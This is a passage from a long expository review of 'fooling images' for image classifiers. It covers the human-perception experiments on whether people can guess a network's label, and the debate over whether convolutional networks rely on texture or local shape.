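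But those fooling images were made before OpenMax existed, so they weren't designed to get past it. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenMax is about as easy to fool as softmax when the attack aims for the stored averages. Something similar probably happened in 2025. The frozen features were good enough to recognise the old fooling images, but a new search could still find others.

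ResNet-50 is an exception for static. Retraining only its last layer reduced the median confidence in directly encoded images from 79.5% to 2.6%, and the share of classes fooled from 96.4% to 35.4%. Its frozen features must therefore already have differed enough between most static and photographs for a weighted sum to separate them, in a way that was hard for the search to get around. The same retraining had almost no effect on AlexNet or ViT-B/16. So retraining only the last layer can help, depending on the network and the type of image.

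Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining gives no meaningful resilience. Their tests don't support such a strong conclusion, because they retrained only the last layer, and the best result of 2015 came from training a whole network. The 2015 result may also be too optimistic, because the new search ran for only 5,000 generations, and the 2025 experiments showed that a longer search can raise the confidence substantially. Gupta and colleagues' pixel-editing method, SPOOF, reached median confidences of at least 97% on all three retrained networks when they allowed it three times as many queries. Nguyen and colleagues also stopped after one round on ImageNet, so they don't show whether a longer search would have found CPPN pictures that fool their retrained AlexNet.

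## Can people tell what the classifier sees?

People can pick out the label a classifier gave to a regular fooling image more often than they would by guessing, but seldom with much precision. They tend to see a colour or curve that fits the label but also fits several others.

People's guesses can help distinguish between the two interpretations of the images because a CPPN contains no information about baseballs. If people can work out that AlexNet labeled an evolved picture "baseball", the picture must contain something visible that they associate with baseballs, and that feature probably evolved because it raised the classifier's confidence. But a correct guess doesn't prove that the visible feature causes the high confidence. A wrong guess is also ambiguous, because the network could be responding to a detail too fine for people to see or to one they see but don't connect with the class.

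Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they didn't test this on people.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) of Johns Hopkins University tested whether people can predict a classifier's answers. They showed people online 48 CPPN images from the 2015 paper, told them that a machine had looked at each picture and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. Each experiment started with 200 participants, and the researchers excluded those who quit or clicked through too fast.

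In the simplest version, people saw each picture with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 pictures. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Almost everyone (98%) did better than chance, and people favoured AlexNet's label for 45 of the 48 pictures.

But a random label is often easy to reject. AlexNet called one round, golden blob a "bagel", and someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" could pick the right one by colour alone. The second experiment therefore asked people to choose between AlexNet's top two labels, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". 91% of people preferred the top label more often than not, and people agreed with AlexNet at above-chance rates on 71% of the pictures. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" in the pictures than a shared colour.

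In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was chosen more often than chance by 88% of the people and for 79% of the pictures. It was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the pictures, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Another group saw the same pictures and labels but were asked "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. Their results were nearly identical, so the agreement doesn't depend on asking people to imagine how a machine thinks.

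People also did better than chance with eight images of evolved static. They saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best. Of the people tested, 81% beat chance. Zhou and Firestone mention that each static image has a small object-like patch, often near the centre, which a viewer may notice on very close inspection.

### Looking like a thing and looking to be that thing

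A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that the fooling images are similar. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than like a baseball or a roof, but nobody would take it for an actual bagel. People can tell resembling a bagel from appearing to be one, but a softmax classifier has no output for that difference. AlexNet can only pick the label that fits best, so "bagel" may be a reasonable answer.

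The participants also had to choose from a list, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily have named the classes without one. Their results therefore fit the remark by Nguyen and colleagues that many of the images begin to make sense once a viewer learns the label.

How much of the 2015 claim holds up depends on how one reads it. Firestone later quoted a message in which Nguyen agreed that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. In the same published exchange, Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2015 paper had said only that it was possible to produce totally unrecognizable images, not that every evolved image was unrecognizable.

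### Above chance, but by how much?

The figure of 88% for the 48-label experiment is easy to misread. It is the share of people who did better than chance, and it doesn't say how often they agreed with AlexNet. Zhou and Firestone had made their data public, and Dujmović and colleagues used them to calculate the mean agreement, which is the percentage of pictures on which an average participant chose the network's label:

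| Task | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images, pick the best match | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 labels, people matched AlexNet on fewer than five of the 48 pictures on average. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

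A high share of people above chance can go with low agreement because the bar for "above chance" was so low. Someone who picks one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Two matches therefore counted as above chance. One match is exactly chance, and Zhou and Firestone counted half of the people with one match as above it. For blindfolded participants, the probability of exactly $k$ matches is

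$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for one match, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%, the share of blindfolded people who would count as agreeing with the network.

The same formula shows how little agreement it takes to get a very high score on this measure. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching AlexNet on each picture, about 98% of them would count as above chance. The real figure of 88% is lower than that, perhaps because some participants were hardly trying. (Firestone thinks that nobody read all 48 labels, as people often answered within a few seconds.)

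Firestone reviewed the critique for *eLife*, which published his signed review alongside the reply from Dujmović and colleagues. He defended the original measure with an analogy. If someone calls a diet totally ineffective, one could test the claim by measuring the dieters' average weight loss or by counting how many lost any weight. If 95% of them lost some, the diet does something, even if the average loss is small. He also pointed out that the 88% is slightly more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% readers might have assumed.

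He is right that the count refutes "totally". The gap between 88% and 45% is very hard to explain unless many of the pictures contain visible information about their class. But the count doesn't justify a phrase like "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices", which Zhou and Firestone used to describe their first experiment. The degree of agreement matters more for whether people see what the classifier sees, and 10% is low even though it is nearly five times chance.

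### A few readable pictures and many unreadable ones

Agreement also varied widely between pictures. It was highest for a few pictures that look like their class, such as the chain-link fence. A second group had some feature of the class, such as the repeating rectangles of the "computer keyboard", and people agreed with AlexNet on these less often, but still more often than chance. On the other 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than chance by the statistical test that Dujmović and colleagues used.

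AlexNet's label was the most popular human choice for only a quarter of the pictures. It was in the top five for 63% of them, but its average rank among the 48 labels was ninth. Since about 30 pictures have ranks between one and five, the other 18 must average around 20 for the overall average to be nine. If people had chosen at random, the average would be 24 or 25. So for those 18 pictures, more than a third of the total, knowing what people saw would have been almost no help in predicting AlexNet's label.

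An earlier experiment, reported in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), found the same spread with a shorter list of labels. Participants saw ten regular images and ten labels that had no obvious features in common, which should have made the task easier. Depending on the image, between 5% and 59% of people chose the network's label, compared with 10% expected by chance. Participants rated their confidence far below the network's 99.6%.

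### Labels that share the visible feature

One of the evolved pictures contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano". If the other choices are "computer keyboard" and "penguin", a person can choose "volcano" without thinking the picture looks much like one. Dujmović and colleagues therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also include something orange and glowing. For each of nine other pictures, they likewise offered the network's label and three others from the ImageNet list that seemed to share the picture's visible features. A second group of 100 people saw the same pictures with random alternatives.

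People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives, but only 28.5% of the time with competing alternatives. The difference between 28.5% and chance (25%) was tiny but still statistically significant.

Firestone objected that this was close to "double-dipping". The researchers see images much as other people do, so if they pick the labels that look best to them, others will naturally find those labels tempting too. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that this was a danger. They had tried to limit it by excluding close relatives of the right answer (for "baseball", they allowed "parallel bars" but not "basketball"), and they didn't claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. Firestone also noted that Zhou and Firestone's second experiment had already shown agreement falling with a more competitive label. But that test was easier,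 because AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its first choice. Its second choice therefore had very little probability, and there is no reason why it should be the label that people find most tempting.

The objection means that 28.5% is not a good estimate of agreement in general, since different competing labels would have given a different number. It doesn't undo the main finding, because the competing labels came from the same list of 1,000 that AlexNet chose from, and AlexNet gave them almost no probability. People could see the orange curve, but to them it suggested a volcano, a lamp and a lighter about equally.

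Part of this contrast could come from comparing people's votes with a softmax output, which exaggerates differences. Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying a similar step to all their participants' votes could also produce "high confidence" in a fooling image. This might work for the chain-link fence, but it seems less likely to work when the network's label has only a small lead, with 28.5% of the votes against an average of 23.8% for each of its three competitors.

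The two teams also argued about whether the features that people use are "superficial". Firestone wrote in his review that he and Zhou had always thought people were making educated guesses from features such as colour. Dujmović and colleagues answered that the 2019 paper had presented its second experiment as evidence against that view, and the paper's text supports them. The argument matters a great deal for using these networks as models of human vision, but less for finding out which features a classifier uses. A network that recognises volcanoes partly by a glowing orange is using colour as a discriminative feature, even if colour is superficial.

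These experiments can't show how AlexNet gets from an orange curve to the single label "volcano". It may respond to the same curve as people do but distinguish shades and shapes that look the same to them. Or it may rely on some other property of the picture, in which case the curve contributes little.

### Other images of the same class

If AlexNet had learned something close to the human idea of a penguin, people should find all the images evolved for its penguin class about equally easy to match to the label. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with the ten classes from their first experiment. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. New participants then saw either the ten best images or the ten worst, each with the network's label and three random labels.

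People agreed with the network's labels far more often than chance for the best images and significantly less often than chance for the worst, although the network was more than 99% confident in both sets. Agreement below chance means that people tended to find a random label more fitting than the network's. In one example from the published exchange, two images evolved for the class "tile roof" had 75% and about 17% agreement.

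This result partly answers a question the 2015 paper left open about separate runs. For each of these ten classes, at least one of the five images reached near certainty with few features that people connect with the class, so visible features like stitches can produce a high score but aren't necessary for one. The experiment compared only the extremes, so it doesn't show how common the unreadable images are. Firestone wasn't surprised by the result, because he and Zhou had expected that these searches might always produce a mixture of images that people can and can't decipher. That is fair, but the mixture also makes one readable picture weak evidence of what the network needs to recognise a class.

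### Digits and static

A further experiment compared all four kinds of evolved image from 2015: regular images and static, each evolved to fool either a network trained on ImageNet or one trained on MNIST. There were ten images of each kind and always ten labels to choose from, so chance was 10%.

Agreement was about 26% for the ImageNet pictures, 13.5% for the regular MNIST images and 10.4% for the MNIST static. The 13.5% may be too high a measure of what people saw, because Dujmović and colleagues found that participants tended to answer "0" or "1" whatever the picture. When the researchers allowed for this preference by looking at only 16 of the 20 MNIST images, average agreement was 10.2%.

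This result complicates the hypothesis that the patterns show learned features, because the bars that recurred across runs on MNIST had been some of the better evidence for it. The bars may well reflect what LeNet learned about digits, but if so, people can see these features plainly and still can't tell from them which digit LeNet will report.

Static made by another method was even harder for people to match to a class. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and used a gradient method to change them until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, assigned the image to a class with more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images next to photographs of a class and chose the one that matched. They scored at chance overall and did not score significantly above chance on any single image.

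Firestone called this the most interesting part of the critique and accepted that people couldn't decipher the images. He attributes the failure to acuity, because a network receives exact pixel values, while human eyes blur fine detail and miss faint contrasts. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main reason, since the same evolutionary search produced both readable and unreadable pictures, and nothing suggests that only the unreadable ones depend on invisible detail. Firestone agrees with them about patterned images but not about static. This distinction seems sensible, because the buttons and curves of a CPPN picture are large enough for anyone to see. Poor eyesight is therefore unlikely to explain why people fail to name its class.

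### Images that fool many networks

Some failures might be due to quirks of the one network that the search targeted. Zhou and Firestone had proposed a "knowable noise" conjecture that allows for this. It applies to attacks that use visible patterns, work on more than one network, survive changes such as rotation, and fool a system with human-level accuracy. They suggest that such attacks will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class.

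The 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way allow a partial test of the conjecture. With random alternatives, people scored well above the 25% expected by chance, as the conjecture predicts. With competing labels, they scored slightly but significantly below it. In both conditions, people did about as well on the ten pictures that Dujmović and colleagues had not selected for transfer, so the 20 were no easier for people to read.

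Two design choices probably lowered the agreement. The first author had already removed pictures that simply looked like their class, and people and networks agree most on those. The competing labels were also based on what 20 other people had called each picture, which gave those labels an advantage. However, using those descriptions also brought the test close to letting people name the pictures freely. The labels the researchers derived from them fitted slightly better, in other people's judgment, than the label nearly all the networks gave. People also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. They seem to see much the same things in these pictures, and the networks also share features with one another, but the two sets of features overlap only in part.

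### Later work on predicting errors

Several later studies asked people about other kinds of images that networks get wrong. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) used ordinary photographs that fool many networks, such as a bird labeled "sundial" because of its shadow and a straw beach umbrella labeled "broom". People could predict which photographs the networks would misclassify and which wrong label they would give, even when the photographs appeared in a continuous stream. The misleading shape or texture is visible in these photographs, as it is in the more readable CPPN pictures.

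*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) examined perturbations, the changes that attacks make to photographs. The researchers showed people 200 perturbations without the photographs and asked what they depicted, with twelve people judging each one. People named the object in the original photograph significantly more often than chance, and did much better than VGG-16, a network that had played no part in making the perturbations. Some perturbations therefore contain visible traces of the original object, which suggests that these attacks work partly by masking its features.

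Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, respond to Zhou and Firestone's results by arguing that predicting a network's mistake is very different from making the same mistake. They prefer error consistency, a stricter measure of whether people and networks find the same individual pictures difficult. In a 2021 comparison of 52 networks on distorted images, even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with one another.

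*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with evolved images that contain object-like forms. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, until two classifiers confidently disagreed about the picture. One might answer "lion" and the other "race car". All four classifiers had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone slightly perturbs a photograph. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

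The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because people chose between two classifiers' answers for each picture, so every choice agreed with exactly one of the two. The design did allow one classifier to do clearly better than the rest, but none did. It also didn't force people to agree with each other, yet the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

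The fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues consider the 2015 fooling images a less direct test of whether people and networks divide up objects in the same way, because classifiers learn to tell classes apart but never learn to tell objects from patterns. Their own pictures avoid this problem, but the networks still agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other, so the mismatch between people and classifiers isn't confined to pictures with no object in them.

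## Do the images show that classifiers rely on texture?

The images alone don't show that classifiers rely on texture. Many of them consist of small parts repeated across the frame, which is what we would expect if classifiers relied on local detail and made little use of an object's overall form. But other kinds of classifier could respond to these images in the same way. Experiments with photographs provide better evidence and suggest that older convolutional networks depend heavily on local detail. Researchers still disagree about whether to call that detail texture or local shape.

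### From repeated buttons to missing structure

Nguyen and colleagues reached their conclusion in three steps:

1. Extra copies of a motif raise AlexNet's confidence, as the small drops in their ablation suggested.
2. A classifier that had properly learned the global structure of objects should be less confident when a picture contains an implausible number of parts, such as many pairs of fox ears or endless remote-control buttons.
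3. Classifiers therefore tend to learn low-level and middle-level features, such as colours, edges and small parts, instead of global structure.

The first step is plausible, though the ablation lacked controls. The second is weaker, because a classifier could use global structure without penalising extra parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier adds 6 to its "red fox" score for a fox-shaped outline and 2 for each pair of ears. A photograph of a fox scores 8. An abstract pattern with five pairs of ears and no outline scores 10, and erasing one pair lowers that to 8. The ablation would therefore suggest that this classifier doesn't use global structure, even though the outline contributes three quarters of its score for a real fox.

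Ordinary training also does little to make a network penalise extra parts. Most photographs with several pairs of fox ears probably show several foxes, so "red fox" is still the right label. A real remote control has dozens of buttons, so the evolved image of one is unusual more for its missing outline than for its number of buttons.

The third step moves from evolved pictures to photographs. A search for high confidence finds features that are enough to produce the label, but the network may also use other features when a photograph contains them. The same team soon qualified its claim in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), which made pictures by gradient ascent with blurring and other constraints. Some of the beetles had structure that spanned more than 100 pixels, in images 227 pixels wide. The team concluded that a network's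 weights encode "not only the jaguar's spots, but to some extent also its four legs", and that earlier pictures may have lacked structure because the constraints on the search were too weak.

The search can also cause repetition. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that each step of gradient ascent towards "ostrich" strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and also starts new fragments elsewhere, such as extra heads. They got far fewer duplicates by first producing one blurry object and then refining the centre of the picture more than the edges. In other runs they started from the average of 15 similar training photographs, and the objects came out more coherent.

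They took this as evidence that networks hold fairly complete information about typical examples of a class. Some of the coherence may come from the averaged photographs and the blurring, so the pictures don't show how much of it came from the network. But they make it hard to argue that the network learned only a few separate details.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the question more directly by giving networks images in which shape and texture point to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and keyboard. A style-transfer program then combined an object photograph with a texture picture by adjusting an image until its contours roughly matched the photograph and its surface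 statistics matched the texture. These statistics describe which visual features tend to occur together, regardless of where they are in the image. This produced 1,280 images, including one of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Four networks classified these cue-conflict images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The table gives the share of answers that followed each cue:

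| | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| People | 4.1% | 95.9% |

These shares leave out every answer that matched neither cue. Wolff and Wolff (2022) repeated the test on a ResNet-50 in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, and about a third of its answers matched neither. The proportion is much higher when networks can choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the top answers of convolutional networks then matched the texture 21% of the time on average, the shape only 4%, and neither about 75%.

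People also had trouble identifying some of the textures. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured how well people agreed on the class of each cue in these images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. Someone who can't identify a texture is likely to answer with the shape, so the 95.9% figure may partly reflect how hard the textures were to name.

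Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with spatially stationary statistics, which roughly means that the same kind of pattern continues throughout. Many bottles side by side are a texture by this definition, though a single bottle is not. Several of their texture pictures for man-made objects consisted of many copies of one object. A fooling image that shows a grid of buttons therefore also counts as a texture, and we would expect a network with a texture bias to label it "remote control".

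However, AlexNet was the least texture-biased of the four networks, and 43% of its decisions followed shape. The claim about missing global structure came from images evolved to fool this network. Even if some of the "shape" decisions depended on local contours, a network that used only texture could not have made so many of them.

Reliance on texture also depends on the training data. The same team made a stylised version of ImageNet by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use shape when texture is uninformative, and ordinary ImageNet training may not require it.

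### Classifying from small patches

ImageNet turns out to require surprisingly little global structure. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of networks called BagNets that cannot use it. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that looks at one small square patch at a time, works out how strongly that patch supports each class, and averages the results over all the patches. The score for class $i$ is

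$$z_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_i \cdot h(x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $N$ patches, and $h$ and $w_i$ are the features and class weights, as in the earlier formula for a network's last layer.

The formula does not include the position of a patch. Brendel and Bethge give the example of five unconnected wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle does. A grid of buttons works the same way. Suppose a picture has 100 patches, and each patch scores 30 for "remote control" if it contains a button and 0 if it doesn't. A photograph with buttons in 20 patches averages 6, while an evolved picture with buttons in 80 averages 24. The 2015 inference is therefore correct for a BagNet, because repeated parts raise the score and the outline of the object matters only through short pieces of edge that fit inside a patch.

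BagNets are quite accurate. The next table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the classifier's five highest-ranked classes. The figures for 9-pixel patches and the standard ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| BagNet, patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| BagNet, patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet, patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
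| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.9% |

The 17-pixel version does about as well as AlexNet, although each patch covers only about 0.6% of the picture. So a network can reach AlexNet's accuracy without using the picture's global structure. That doesn't prove that AlexNet also ignores global structure, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by different means.

Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with several standard networks. In one test they scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program that keeps local features but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise.

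Another test measured whether distant parts of a photograph affect each other's contribution to the score. The researchers masked patches one at a time, added up the changes in the score, and compared the sum with the change from masking all the patches together. The two are equal in a BagNet because each patch contributes independently. They were also similar in VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks such as ResNet and DenseNet showed more interaction. This tests the use of global structure better than erasing buttons from an evolved picture does, because it uses photographs and would detect a network in which a wheel adds more to the score when a bicycle frame is attached to it. The comparison did not include AlexNet.

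The patches that provided the most evidence for a class often contained recognisable parts. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and treated typewriter keys as evidence of a handheld computer. For the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for photographs, the best evidence was often human fingers on a greenish background. Few people would call a beak or a finger a texture. BagNets show how well a network can classify images from local features alone, but those features include local shape.

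### How much of the picture the texture covers

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. A network could therefore rely on texture because it covers more of the image. Wolff and Wolff tested this with small synthetic images that combined colours, shapes and textures. The networks they trained tended to rely on whichever feature covered more pixels, and showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture when they covered similar areas.

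They then edited the cue-conflict images. On the original images, 78.6% of ResNet-50's decisions followed texture. This fell to 33.7% when they replaced the background with plain white, and to 12.3% when they also shrank the object to half its size. Masking the background removes texture, but it also gives the object a sharp outline that the stylised image often lacked, so some of the change may come from a stronger shape cue.

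In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) found the same trend with a method adapted from research on children. They checked whether a network's internal features for one image were closer to those for a second image with the same shape or a third with the same texture. As they faded the background to white, every network matched by shape more often. ResNet-50 went from 2% shape matches to slightly above 50%. An untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape in this test, so overlapping pixels may explain part of the effect. But when the researchers put the objects in random positions, all the networks still matched by shape more often than chance.

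In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that convolutional networks pool local evidence from all positions, so a texture that fills the frame has a built-in advantage over a shape that doesn't. This problem also affects the fooling images, since a grid of buttons fills the frame and the picture has no competing outline. AlexNet's confidence that the grid is a remote control shows how far a large number of buttons can raise the score, but shows little about how much the buttons contribute in a photograph that also includes the remote's case, the table under it and perhaps a hand.

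### Taking cues out of photographs

Burgert and colleagues also criticised the cue-conflict test because the transferred textures carried colour and bits of contour, and because the icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged answers based on shape. Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls.

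They used 800 ImageNet-style photographs from the same 16 categories and altered each in four ways. They cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph.

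The table shows how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

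ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely heavily on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With a newer training recipe that used more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Some other newer networks, such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, still kept less than 25%.

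However, the two alterations differ in strength, so the figures of 80% and 28% are not a fair comparison of texture and shape. The team found that a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced the network's accuracy much more, but the stronger filters the team tried also removed more of the shape.

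Shuffling also creates a false edge at every border between tiles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these artefacts and note that some newer networks may be less affected by shuffling because their training included similar alterations, such as blanking out squares of the image. This could explain part of the rise from 28% to 62%.

The 28% is compatible with a network that uses nothing larger than an eye or a wheel. BagNets do well with patches of 33 pixels, but shuffling would probably hurt them badly too. The tiles in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch fits entirely inside a tile in only 5 × 5 = 25 of 37 × 37 = 1,369 possible positions, or about 2%. Nearly all the other patches cross a border and mix pieces that were never neighbours.

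The experiment is weaker evidence for the 2015 claim about global structure than it may seem, because people also did well on the shuffled images. The basic ResNet-50 lost about 17% of its accuracy when nine large tiles were shuffled, which suggests that it can recognize objects without much of their overall arrangement. But people lost only 3.5%, and they do know what a dog looks like as a whole. A tile 75 pixels wide can contain a complete face, which is often enough for both people and networks to name an animal.

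Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression method for not fully accounting for low-level texture, which is fair given how much texture the filter leaves. They also object to its reliance on ratios, but this seems less serious because the suppression paper reports original accuracies alongside the relative ones. Their own test uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. By this measure, the networks use both cues but do somewhat better with texture.

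In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) found evidence that classifiers rely on texture in unaltered photographs. They first showed networks artificial pictures of textures with no object in them, and the networks classified more than 25,000 of these as objects with over 96% confidence. These pictures resemble the regular fooling images, although no search had optimised them for the label. The researchers then sorted ImageNet photographs by the texture each seemed to contain. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the texture most strongly associated with their class and those with other textures.

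The second result is weaker than it looks because part of the link between unusual textures and errors is built into the method. Hoak and colleagues decide which texture a photograph contains by comparing the network's output for it with the network's typical outputs for each kind of texture. If the network mislabels a photograph "honeycomb", the method will tend to assign it a honeycomb-like texture because of that mistake. In a check with ten people who chose among four textures, 61% of the choices matched the method's, against 25% expected by chance, so the method does track something visible. But it can't show how much of the 66% is due to texture.

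### Are buttons and stitches texture or local shape?

The answer depends on whose definition one uses:

| | Texture | Shape | A grid of buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | A region with the same statistics throughout | Contours that describe an object's 3D form | Texture |
| Burgert and colleagues | Repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail | Contours and spatial arrangement, including those of parts | Both |
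| Kim and colleagues | A pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes | Geometric structure that doesn't repeat, whether global or local | Texture |

A single button would count as local shape under all three definitions. When the button is repeated in a grid, the whole grid counts as texture under two of them, but under the third it can be a repetitive pattern made of part-level contours.

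The stitches on the evolved baseball are a harder case. They repeat along a line, but the white areas between the lines contain none, so the picture doesn't have the same statistics throughout. Kim and colleagues' definition of a texture also requires a small patch to be recognisable as part of the whole, and a patch of plain white wouldn't be recognisable as part of a baseball. The curve of a seam doesn't repeat and would count as shape. The stitches could reasonably count as a texture and the seam as a local shape, but a classifier may not separate the two.

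Laboratory procedures don't settle whether a feature is shape or texture. If the alterations used by Burgert and colleagues were applied to the evolved "remote control", the bilateral filter would probably leave its large, high-contrast buttons mostly intact. The label should then survive, which would suggest that the buttons are shape. But if the buttons are much smaller than a tile, shuffling the tiles would produce another, slightly broken grid of buttons. The label might survive that too, which would suggest that the buttons are texture. No one seems to have run this test on CPPN images, and it would be more useful than further argument about what counts as texture.

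This dispute matters less for the original claim than for the later debate. Nguyen and colleagues wrote about low-level and middle-level features, which include both the surface pattern and the shape of a button. If Burgert's team is right that older networks depend mainly on local shape, that is evidence against a texture bias, but it fits this part of the 2015 claim fairly well.

### Are texture-biased networks easier to fool?

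In the available figures, the network with the stronger texture bias was harder to fool with CPPN images. ResNet-50 followed texture in 77.9% of its cue-conflict decisions and AlexNet in 57.1%, but in the re-implementation by Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50's median confidence in CPPN images was 52% and AlexNet's was 91%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reliance on texture were the main reason that these images fool classifiers.

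Vision transformers don't fit the prediction either. Tartaglini and colleagues cite earlier work that found them less texture-biased than convolutional networks. In their own test with white backgrounds, vision transformers matched images by shape 70–80% of the time, well above ResNet-50. But ViT-B/16, one of the designs they tested, had a median confidence of 79% in CPPN images, so it too was easier to fool than ResNet-50.

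Three networks are weak evidence, because even if the two properties were unrelated, the most texture-biased of the three would be the hardest to fool one time in three. The networks also differ in age, size, accuracy and general level of confidence, any of which could affect the result. The two sets of figures may also come from different trained copies of the networks, and Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 can rely on very different features depending on how it is trained. With the newer training, its profile was much the same as their vision transformer's, which casts doubt on the idea that the transformer architecture itself reduces texture bias.

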